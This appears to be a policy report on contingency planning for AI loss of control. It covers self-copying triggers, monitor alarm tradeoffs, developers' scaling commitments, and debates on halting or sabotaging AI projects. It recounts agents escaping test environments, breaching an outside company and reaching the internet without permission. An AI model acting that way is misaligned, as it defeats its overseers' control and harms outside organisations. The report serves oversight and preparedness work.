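| Trigger | An agent installs its own weights on a fresh machine in 3 of 10 trials | An agent tries to copy itself outside a test, or model weights move without explanation | A copy is running on an outside computer, or staff cannot rule this out within 30 minutes of an alert |
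| Measurement | Monthly test on a sealed network, run by people who do not build the agent | Monitors on every run that uses tools, checked weekly with a planted transfer | Alerts, hosts' machine and billing records, reports from outsiders |
| Who decides | Head of testing, or deputy | Duty security manager, or deputy | Duty security manager at first, then the chief executive |
| Action | Keep the agent on a sealed network; finish the host agreements | Stop that run, save the logs, look for a second copy | Find out whether the weights are outside; have hosts remove copies; stop all runs of that model |
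| Whom to tell | The board, within a week | Chief executive and hosts, within an hour | Hosts at once, government within four hours, affected organisations within a day, the public within three days |
| Stand down when | All five hosts have signed and a drill has succeeded | Staff have found the cause, and an outside reviewer has tested the fix | Hosts' records show no copies for 30 days, and an outside reviewer agrees |

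Resources: agreements with the five hosts, two engineers on call at all hours, and £200,000 a year.

Review: every six months, after any event at Level 2 or 3, and before training starts on a new model.

The removal drill uses 20 harmless programs and takes place twice a year, once over a public holiday. The drill fails if any program is still running after a week.

Level 1 ends when the protections are ready. A fall in the agent's score does not end it, since an ability seldom goes away and a lower score might be luck. None of the levels depends on what the agent wants. Level 3 includes no order for the hosts to disconnect all their customers, because that could do more harm than H.

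### False alarms and missed alarms

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer escape attempts but interrupts more harmless work. Suppose staff watch 10,000 agent runs a month, and in 10 of them the agent tries to copy itself. Each unstopped attempt costs £500,000, and staff always stop an attempt in time if it sets off an alarm. They might respond to every alarm by stopping one run, which costs £2,000, or by stopping every agent for a day, which costs £100,000.

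| Monitor setting | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Missed | Monthly loss, stopping one run | Monthly loss, stopping every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10 | 999 | 0 | £2.0m | £100.9m |
| Middle | 9 | 100 | 1 | £0.7m | £11.4m |
| Strict | 6 | 10 | 4 | £2.0m | £3.6m |
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 10 | £5.0m | £5.0m |

If staff stop only one run, the middle setting is best, even though only 9 of its 109 alarms are genuine. Most are false because harmless runs are so common. A manager who noticed how many alarms were false might switch the monitor off, which would raise the monthly loss to £5 million.

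If staff stop every agent, the middle setting is more than twice as bad as having no monitor, and the strict one is best. Drastic actions therefore need stronger evidence, which is why the plan for H has three levels. The best setting also depends on how common real attempts are. If only one run in 10,000 contained a real attempt, the strict setting would be slightly better even when staff stop just a single run. Nobody knows the rate for H, so staff should expect to adjust the monitor as they learn more.

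OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a real rule of this kind. When the company's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a good default, because uncertainty leads to a pause instead of more discussion. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that the safeguards will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks.

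### If-then commitments and tripwires

AI developers began setting triggers in advance in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, worked with METR on the idea of a "responsible scaling policy", and Anthropic published the first one that September. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky explained the general method, which he called if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place or delay its work until it does.

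His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to ensure that determined users could not get that help and that terrorists could not steal the weights. A developer that could not do both should not release the model or even store it.

Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about timing could still agree on such a promise. Someone who expects the capability soon can expect the protections soon, while someone who doubts it will ever arrive has agreed to little more than running tests. In the case of H, too, a sceptic loses very little by promising to keep any agent that passes the copying test on a sealed network.

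The capability that sets off the promise is called a tripwire. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for choosing one:

- It is connected to a plausible way of causing harm.
- The protections are difficult to put in place.
- The possible damage is very high, for example a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
- The description is clear enough to guide a demanding test.
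- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

Under the second criterion, the developer should adopt quick and cheap protections now rather than wait for a tripwire. For example, it can check the emergency phone numbers for H right away, but it needs a trigger for withdrawing a profitable agent from sale.

Karnofsky also wanted each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. Most tests are much easier than the feared task, so failing one is reassuring, but passing one is only weak evidence that a model could do the task itself. In an easy test for H, an agent might have to install some software. In a limit eval, it might be given a budget and left for a month in a sealed imitation of the hosting market while staff tried to remove it. An agent that passed might still fail in the real world, but there would be no better test left to run, so Karnofsky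 would have its developer assume a strong possibility that it has the capability. He also recommended that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest a tripwire is near.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and the promise of ASL-3 changed what the company did. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the policy led researchers to prioritise filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and brought together departments that had other priorities. He isn't sure the filters were worth the effort, but believes they would have been weaker without the policy. He was by then responsible for much of the policy, so this is an insider's judgement. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 more companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and the frameworks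 served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic had promised to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. On 24 February 2026, it published a new version of its policy without that promise. The new version turned some of the strongest protections into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would not necessarily follow alone. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added public safety goals and a regular Risk Report.

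Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to reach the higher levels of protection. For the third, it cited a RAND report that described the highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible".

The first reason matters most for anyone writing a trigger. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of weapons assistance was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this uncertain range a grey zone, and fears that a company that paused alone in it would mostly seem to be crying wolf. Anthropic's experience suggests that an ambiguous result can justify a company's own moderate precautions but will rarely persuade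 its competitors to adopt expensive ones.

Anthropic also argued that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could mean a pause. Any plan has this problem if the action would burden the people who take the measurement. Under the plan for H, people who do not build the agent run the Level 1 test, though they still work for the same company.

Many readers felt misled. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another objection was that a promise the company could change at any time was never a commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large revisions, and that he had argued for such policies because they could lead to regulation, not because they could lead to a voluntary pause.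 He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

The old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund therefore think the change was smaller than it looked, and that openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping it and using the clause. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

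Their overall judgement seems fair, but a planner could have seen the problem in 2023. Anthropic had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, so nobody could list the resources their protections would require. A pledge to pause until those protections exist might mean pausing for several years, and few companies will agree to that without knowing what their competitors will do.

### The Hugging Face incident

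In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI took eight days to notice. It already had monitors, but had concentrated them on the work it considered most dangerous. Some training and testing with tools went unmonitored, so a trigger that relied on monitoring was of little use there.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay is an easy test because the designers already know what happened. An incident in September was better evidence. When a research model reached the internet without permission,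 the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI also showed that it could stop work. Immediately after the July incident, it halted its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restored a limited service and decided case by case what else could restart. Later, it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

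Disclosure went less smoothly. In October, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI had been reviewing its models' activity since July and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. OpenAI was right to tell them, but the number suggests that Hugging Face was far from the only organisation affected, and that some of the others might not have found out without the review. A plan should therefore include a search for earlier cases once one is discovered.

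### OpenAI's Critical model and its pauses

While OpenAI was dealing with the incident, it was testing Astra, a model that was not involved. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, a set of if-then commitments. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general instruction.

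OpenAI acted on this doubt without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused only those activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says this may be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

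On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest training run, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, its first model at that level. It judged the new safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. It had also turned the July incident into a test that gave models a chance to attack nearby systems instead of solving a hard task. An earlier model without its usual safeguards attacked in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI both wrote the test and trained Astra, and a model that behaves well in an imitation of a past incident may not behave well in a new one.

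The September incident led to another pause, this time in training OpenAI's most capable models. The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that training resumed on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI sent teams of agents to look for ways out of the new environment and repaired the weaknesses they found. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company was running its most advanced training without live internet access and requiring a safety review before each new stage. It still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

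The pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work for days or weeks when its conditions for restarting are achievable, but not that it would stop for years, as Anthropic feared its old pledge might require. Outsiders also had little ability to check the repairs. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

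Governments have so far mostly asked for assessments and reports. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a California law that requires developers to identify, respond to and report serious incidents, including loss of control, and a European code that requires them to assess and reduce that risk. A bill in the US Senate would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such incidents are. These measures would help with detection and disclosure, but to act on a Level 3 event, a government also needs an official with the legal power to call the hosts.

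### When companies move the thresholds

Critics complain that developers redraw their thresholds as models approach them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic's requirements changed "somewhat when inconvenient". Anthropic's next threshold for AI research used to be a model that could fully automate the work of its entry-level researchers. In the 2026 version of the policy, it is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This was roughly the old definition of a higher threshold, so Anthropic has dropped the lower one, along with a promise to make a detailed case that the risks were acceptable.

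OpenAI's rules have changed too. Under its original framework, it could not further develop a model that still counted as Critical after safeguards. In 2026 it allowed work on Astra to continue wherever stricter controls were in place. The two rules may be compatible if the safeguards lowered the risk enough, but someone who remembered the first might well have expected a complete halt. Axios' *Openai to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. OpenAI says it needs one approach covering both training and release, and the July incident is a good argument for that because it happened before any release.

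Some critics want developers to keep "retroactive" commitments, meaning promises a careful person would have made in 2020. One example is a promise to pause if a model appeared to deceive its developers. These critics point out that models have since done this or come close, and argue that developers should pause now as though they had made the promise.

This exercise usefully shows how much people have got used to, but it is too easy to manipulate to serve as a rule. Nobody knows what they would have written in 2020, and a critic who knows what happened next can choose the promise that gives the answer they want. Someone writing then might also have pictured a model deceiving people in ordinary use, not in a test designed to provoke it.

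A developer can deal with most of the problem by keeping its old triggers on the record. When it revises a trigger, it could publish how its current models score against both the old and new versions, and apply the old version to any model it has already begun to test. The developer of H might have good reason to raise the Level 1 trigger from three successes to six, but it should not do so in the week an agent scores four, which meets the old trigger but not the new one.

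### Measures that help even if H never appears

Developers can prepare for a loss of control without first deciding where to set the thresholds. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, starts from the view that people don't yet understand which abilities and dispositions would lead to a loss of control. It therefore focuses on three things people can already decide: where they use a system, what it can access, and what it has permission to do.

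Suppose a hospital wants an agent to reorder supplies. Its managers would first ask whether a mistake could spread to other systems, such as the one that schedules operations. They would then go through each tool the agent might have and consider what else the agent could do with it. The agent needs the stock list and the order form, but not the ability to rent computers. Finally, they would give it only the permissions it needs to do the job, perhaps with a limit of £10,000 an order. These steps would limit the damage from a hostile agent, a faulty one, or a clerk who has stolen the agent's password.

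An agent that must ask before each order saves less time, so managers will be tempted to relax these limits. A capable enough agent may also get around them, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Permissions are a good first layer, but the hospital also needs monitoring and a way to switch the agent off.

Stix and colleagues also sort losses of control by severity and by how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss does great damage but people can still contain it, and a "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as human extinction. These categories would help a planner match the response to the event, although their boundaries are rough and the underlying chart uses economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and difficulty of stopping.

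The report's practical advice holds up without its less convincing claim that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. The report gives two plausible reasons for this claim, that competition will lead people to give AI systems more access and that even well-behaved systems sometimes malfunction. But almost any possible accident becomes likely given unlimited time, and the report does not estimate how soon this one might happen or how severe it would be.

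Jackson (2026) of RAND defends preparation on economic grounds in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Jackson argues that if AI accidents become normal in this sense, a country's success will depend on the benefits that remain after it has paid for the accidents.

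Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from advanced AI but loses 30 to accidents, while another starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 10. After n years, the first has 70n and the second has 90(n − 2), so the second pulls ahead after nine years. The numbers are invented, and a real early leader might use its head start to stay in front. But the example shows how preparation could be worth a delay even without a catastrophe. Jackson adds that individuals, companies and local governments can do much of this work, so it need not wait for national policy.

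Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar reasoning to rivalry between states. They worry that a race to AGI could lead to war if governments believe the first to reach it will dominate everyone else. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to come through the transition safely, whatever its pace, and to keep options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down. One risk is that rivals might see the defences as preparation for an attack.

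Participants in one of RAND's Day After AGI exercises, about a robot insurgency, reached similar conclusions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that they prioritized fast analysis of AI and computer attacks, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The opinions of people playing a game don't prove that these measures would work, but they suggest that officials notice such gaps quickly once they have to respond, which is a good reason to rehearse.

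### Fantasy documents

The American sociologist Lee Clarke, in his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, calls plans that could never work "fantasy documents". One of his cases is the plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, which covered a spill of 200,000 barrels and called for equipment to reach the scene within about five hours. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there and spilled somewhat more than that. The response barge was out of service with its equipment unloaded, and it took more than twice the planned time to arrive. Crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

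Clarke argues that organisations use such documents to persuade regulators and the public that they have a danger under control. The writers need not be lying. They often start from something they can do, such as cleaning up a small spill, and assume that a huge spill needs only more of the same. A developer that has removed one runaway program from one host might similarly assume that it could remove 20 copies of H from five hosts.

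Several signs give a fantasy document away:

- It depends on people who have not agreed to help. If the hosts' lawyers have never seen the plan, the developer should assume that they will want to read it during the emergency.
- Its numbers are all promises. "Hosts will remove copies within a day" means little until someone has timed them.
- Nobody has rehearsed it, or every rehearsal has succeeded. Staff who always pass are probably taking an easy test.
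- It requires more than the organisation has. If removing one copy occupies two engineers for a day, removing 20 copies in a day takes 40 engineers, and the plan for H pays for two on call.
- No result would ever set it off, or the person who decides whether the trigger has been met would lose a bonus by saying yes.

Anthropic's pledge to pause at its higher safety levels had at least one of these signs, because it depended on protections the company could not supply alone. OpenAI's arrangements have fewer, because staff have used them in real incidents. However, the company itself still decides when it is safe to restart.

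The one-page plan for H has several weaknesses. None of its five hosts has signed an agreement, its 30-minute limit comes from another company, and it doesn't provide enough engineers if many copies appear at once. The developer could reduce the shortage by having the hosts' staff remove the copies, but it would need to put that in the agreements and then test it over a public holiday.

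## The argument from worst cases to pre-emptive suppression

The plan for System H does nothing drastic until a test or an alert sets it off. Some people think this is already too late, and that if an escape could be catastrophic, the obvious precaution is to stop anyone from building H. At its simplest, their argument goes like this:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. If a catastrophe is possible, people are justified in doing whatever would prevent it.
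3. Suppressing advanced AI would prevent it.
4. Waiting for evidence about a particular system would be too late.
5. So people should suppress advanced AI now.

The pre-emptive suppression recommended in the last line means banning, disabling, sabotaging or deleting AI systems or projects before there is evidence that the particular system or project is dangerous. If the four premises are true, the conclusion is hard to avoid, so a critic has to say which premise is false. Premise 2 is false as stated, but careful advocates of early restriction replace it with a claim about how large the risk is, and rely mostly on premise 4.

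### Three targets

"Suppress advanced AI" could refer to very different actions, depending on the target.

| | All frontier development | A rival's project | A particular AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A treaty bans large training runs everywhere | One state hacks another's data centre | A developer deletes H's weights |
| Who bears the loss | Everyone who would have used the new systems | The rival state and its companies | The developer, its users and possibly the system |
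| Evidence it needs | Nobody can tell safe training runs from dangerous ones in advance | This project is close to a dangerous result | Tests and logs from this system |
| How it could backfire | The work moves out of inspectors' sight | The rival retaliates | Hidden copies survive |

Arguments for pre-emptive suppression often reach conclusions that are broader or narrower than their evidence supports. Someone shows that an agent copied itself in a laboratory, which is evidence about that agent, and concludes that every country should stop training large models. Someone else gives a general reason to fear superintelligence and concludes that their government may attack a rival's data centre, although the reason applies equally to their own government's data centres.

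### Possibility treated as certainty

Premise 1 is modest and probably true. The RAND team that studied extinction could not rule out every route it examined. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American that someone could plausibly create, perhaps unintentionally, an AI with all four of the abilities it would need to cause extinction.

It is harder to say how likely a catastrophe is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, cites what appears to be the same survey for the claim that the median researcher gave at least a 10% chance. The share answering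 10% or more ranged from about 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was asked. The survey shows that many AI researchers are worried, but their opinions are not a measurement of the risk.

Premise 2 ignores probability. The best-known example of this reasoning is the "one percent doctrine", which the journalist Ron Suskind described in a 2006 book of that name. In November 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. By Suskind's account, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty in its response. He added that the response mattered, not the analysis.

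A 1% chance of nuclear terrorism is enormous, and Cheney was right to want urgent action. But treating a 1% chance as a certainty, as his doctrine does, can lead to the wrong action. Suppose that sabotaging a rival's AI project would avert a loss of 10,000 if the project is dangerous, but would provoke retaliation that causes a loss of 500 whether or not it is. If the chance of danger is 1%, sabotage averts an expected loss of only 100, so it is a bad choice. An official who treats the danger as certain will think sabotage averts a loss of 10,000, twenty times the loss from retaliation.

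Like the strong precautionary principle, the doctrine undermines itself, since it also requires treating a 1% chance that the sabotage starts a nuclear war as a certainty. In practice, officials will probably apply it only to the danger they were most recently briefed on.

### Pre-emption and prevention

In 2010, Ben Anderson, a British geographer, distinguished three ways of acting on a feared future. Preparedness means accepting that the event may happen and limiting the damage. Precaution means intervening against an identified danger before the harm becomes irreversible, even if the science is unsettled. Pre-emption means acting against a threat that has not yet taken shape.

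Preparedness, precaution and pre-emption are all possible responses to H. Keeping a list of emergency contacts is preparedness. Keeping an agent on a sealed network because it copied itself in repeated tests is precaution. Banning month-long agents because one of them might someday turn out like H is pre-emption, and it is hard to say where such bans should stop, since shorter-running agents might turn out that way too.

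In the ethics of war, "pre-emption" means almost the opposite of what it means in this report. It means striking first against an imminent attack, while prevention means striking at a danger that may come later. Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, set out the usual criteria in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). A state may strike first if its opponent shows a manifest intent to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. Walzer thought Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 met this standard, but he rejected wars fought merely to stop a rival from growing stronger. By his criteria, what this report calls pre-emptive suppression is nearly always preventive.

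While H is unbuilt, it does not meet these criteria, because it has no observable intent and is preparing nothing. Copies of H spreading across outside computers come much closer, although investigators may not know whether a goal or a faulty script is causing the spread. A rival's AI project falls in between, because the rival is preparing to build a powerful system but not necessarily to attack.

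Walzer wrote about war, and his criteria apply much less to ordinary law. A state that bans a pesticide, regulates its own companies or signs a treaty isn't striking anyone, so it doesn't have to wait for an attack. A negotiated halt is therefore much easier to justify than sabotage, even when the same fear motivates both.

The obvious reply is that by the time a danger from AI is imminent, nobody will be able to stop it. People defend Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in a similar way. Iraq was years from having a bomb, but Israel said it had to strike before the reactor contained fuel, because bombing it afterwards would spread radioactive material. This is stronger than a general appeal to urgency because it specifies what would become impossible and when. (Scholars still dispute whether the attack helped, and some think it drove Iraq to pursue a bomb harder and in secret.)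 For H, a comparable moment might be when someone connects it to the internet, or perhaps when its developer starts to train it. Anyone defending premise 4 has to give a reason for choosing the earlier moment.

### The case for a halt before training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, give the best available reason. Scher and colleagues, who work there, argue roughly as follows:

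1. Developers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line. It emerges from training, and nobody can say with certainty how the system will act in situations unlike those it was trained on.
2. Nobody knows how much training it takes to produce particularly dangerous abilities.
3. The hardest safety problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.
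4. A safe limit must therefore apply before training begins, and must be low enough to allow for error.

They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit new training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The 10^24 limit is low. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations, and training OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model about five times. People could keep using existing AI systems. To check compliance, inspectors would monitor any site with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s sold for about $500,000 in total in 2025.

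Their argument depends on how likely extinction is, not just on whether it is possible. They say that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.1% could accept the rest of their reasoning and still reject the halt.

The claim that nobody can predict dangerous abilities has good support. Goldstein cites 2022 research in which larger models could suddenly do tasks that smaller models could not do at all. Other researchers have since argued that many of these jumps appear only because of how the tests were scored, and that progress looks smoother on finer scales. But whether the next model can hack into a bank is a pass-or-fail question for an official, and forecasters have done badly at predicting even ordinary test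 scores.

It is less clear that this uncertainty requires a halt before training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. However, those agents had tools and found a route to the internet, so the incident supports sealing off test systems at least as much as not training them. MIRI's researchers would probably answer that a superintelligence would escape any enclosure. They may be right, but nobody can test that claim without a superintelligence.

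If nobody knows how much training is dangerous, even the proposed limit of 10^24 operations might be unsafe. Algorithms will also improve. If their efficiency tripled each year, for example, then after four years a training run at the limit would achieve what takes 8.1 × 10^25 operations today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms and enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers, a much more intrusive policy than counting chips.

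They openly acknowledge that the agreement would give up beneficial AI, impose losses on companies and financial markets, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also concede that it would fail unless it covered the world. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that China's leading company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without making others comply, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Their argument therefore doesn't support a ban in one country alone. Their plan also includes disrupting other states' superintelligence projects if necessary, so a general halt could turn into an attack on a particular rival, which needs a separate justification.

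*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development if governments decide to. More people could accept this than a halt itself. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual halt, but argue that even people who doubt the need for one should want to be able to stop. An Off Switch is close to a contingency plan for the whole industry, and the decision to use it can wait for a trigger. It would still burden people even if it were never used, because somebody has to track the chips, and a government that can shut down any data centre could abuse that power.

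### Vermeer's reply and what each side must show

Vermeer rejects a shutdown. He says it makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI. He says they do care, and shouldn't give up those benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe", even extinction. Besides the steps on nuclear arsenals and pandemics, he recommends investing in AI safety research.

He is right that forgone benefits count. A patient who dies during a 20-year halt gets nothing from an AI system that arrives in year 21 and would have helped cure them. But people who support a halt need not be indifferent to the benefits. They might value them highly and want to receive them later, with less chance of dying first.

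A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. If new AI systems would bring benefits worth one unit a year, a 20-year halt gives up 20 units. A halt that lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 4% is worthwhile if the loss from the catastrophe would exceed 20 / 0.06, or about 333 units. If the halt lowers the chance from 1% to 0.5%, the loss has to exceed 20 / 0.005, or 4,000 units. Many people would say that extinction is worse than losing 333 years of benefits, and some would say it is worse than losing 4,000. The loss from a disaster that society recovered from within a decade would probably be smaller than both figures.

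MIRI's researchers therefore have to show both that the risk is high and how far a halt would lower it. The reduction depends on whether the halt would be worldwide, how long it would last, and whether safety research would progress in the meantime. A 20-year halt would mostly postpone the danger if safety researchers learned nothing during it. MIRI's researchers also need to say what would end the halt. They would end it when developers can proceed safely, but a trigger for standing down should describe a result that would establish this, and they have not described one.

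Neither side has yet shown what its argument requires. Vermeer has to show how much of the benefit depends on new frontier systems, since MIRI's proposal would leave existing ones in use. He also has to explain why "highly uncertain" should mean "unlikely enough to accept". He can't easily claim that the chance of extinction is low, because his team doubted that numerical forecasts of it were much use to policymakers, and its study didn't consider whether AI would try to cause it.

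### Deterrence by sabotage

A government might accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that its rivals will agree to stop. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expected that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that its rivals, not trusting it to hold back, would sabotage its project before it succeeded. If every state knows this, the threat of sabotage should deter them all from trying.

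The threatened sabotage would start with covert operations that spoil training runs and could end with physical attacks on data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such attacks are feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. They call the approach "preemption", although by Walzer's criteria it would usually be prevention, and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

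Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND doubt that the threat would work. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state that has a 20% chance of escaping sabotage. Carrying on is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, and giving up is worth nothing. To deter that state, its rivals would have to impose a further loss of more than 25 when the sabotage succeeds, since 0.8 × 25 = 20. They might do so with sanctions or wider attacks, but they would then be threatening more than an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still help by making the state spend money on defences and steering it away from the riskiest methods.

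The critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research by AI systems. They expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also note that vague threats can deter. American generals, for example, have never specified exactly which cyberattacks would lead to a nuclear response. But intelligence recursion would be very hard to measure from outside. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, found some of the best evidence ambiguous, and foreign spies advising on whether to attack would probably know less.

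In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's progress with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, and that their plan would reduce them through inspections, continuing talks and agreed steps of escalation. They are partly right, since states would spy on one another's AI projects with or without a doctrine. But they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage. This would create a new danger if governments adopted the norms but neglected the inspections, which are harder to arrange.

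The two sides disagree most sharply about defence. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and protect its data centres so that nobody could gain by attacking them. He argues that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could get away with a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, and would take such protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of belligerent intentions. That seems a poor inference, because a state that only feared attack would also protect its data centres. Barnett and Scher add that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model and weak enough to let rival governments watch and sabotage it.

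Mazarr's alternative combines promises not to attack, better intelligence, continued AI development and, above all, resilience. It depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. If he is wrong, promises and sturdy infrastructure might not be enough.

Both plans also treat each country as a single decision-maker. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which breaks the argument for MAIM into premises and collects the reasons for and against each, observes that this assumption fits China fairly well but that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States. A threat that frightens the White House may not influence an engineer starting a training run. More hopefully, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that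 shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation when added to a game-theory model of the race.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

MAIM assumes that states would readily attack to stop a rival from getting ahead. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines this assumption through three scenarios for how the pressure to attack might lead to war. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Both findings are informed judgements, because the paper doesn't put numbers on them and scenarios can't establish a frequency.

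A state that already has AGI may expect to win easily, while a state without it would be attacking a rival that is about to become stronger. If so, MAIM puts too much emphasis on the state that is behind, when the leading state may be more dangerous, particularly if its leaders believe they have a year to act before others catch up.

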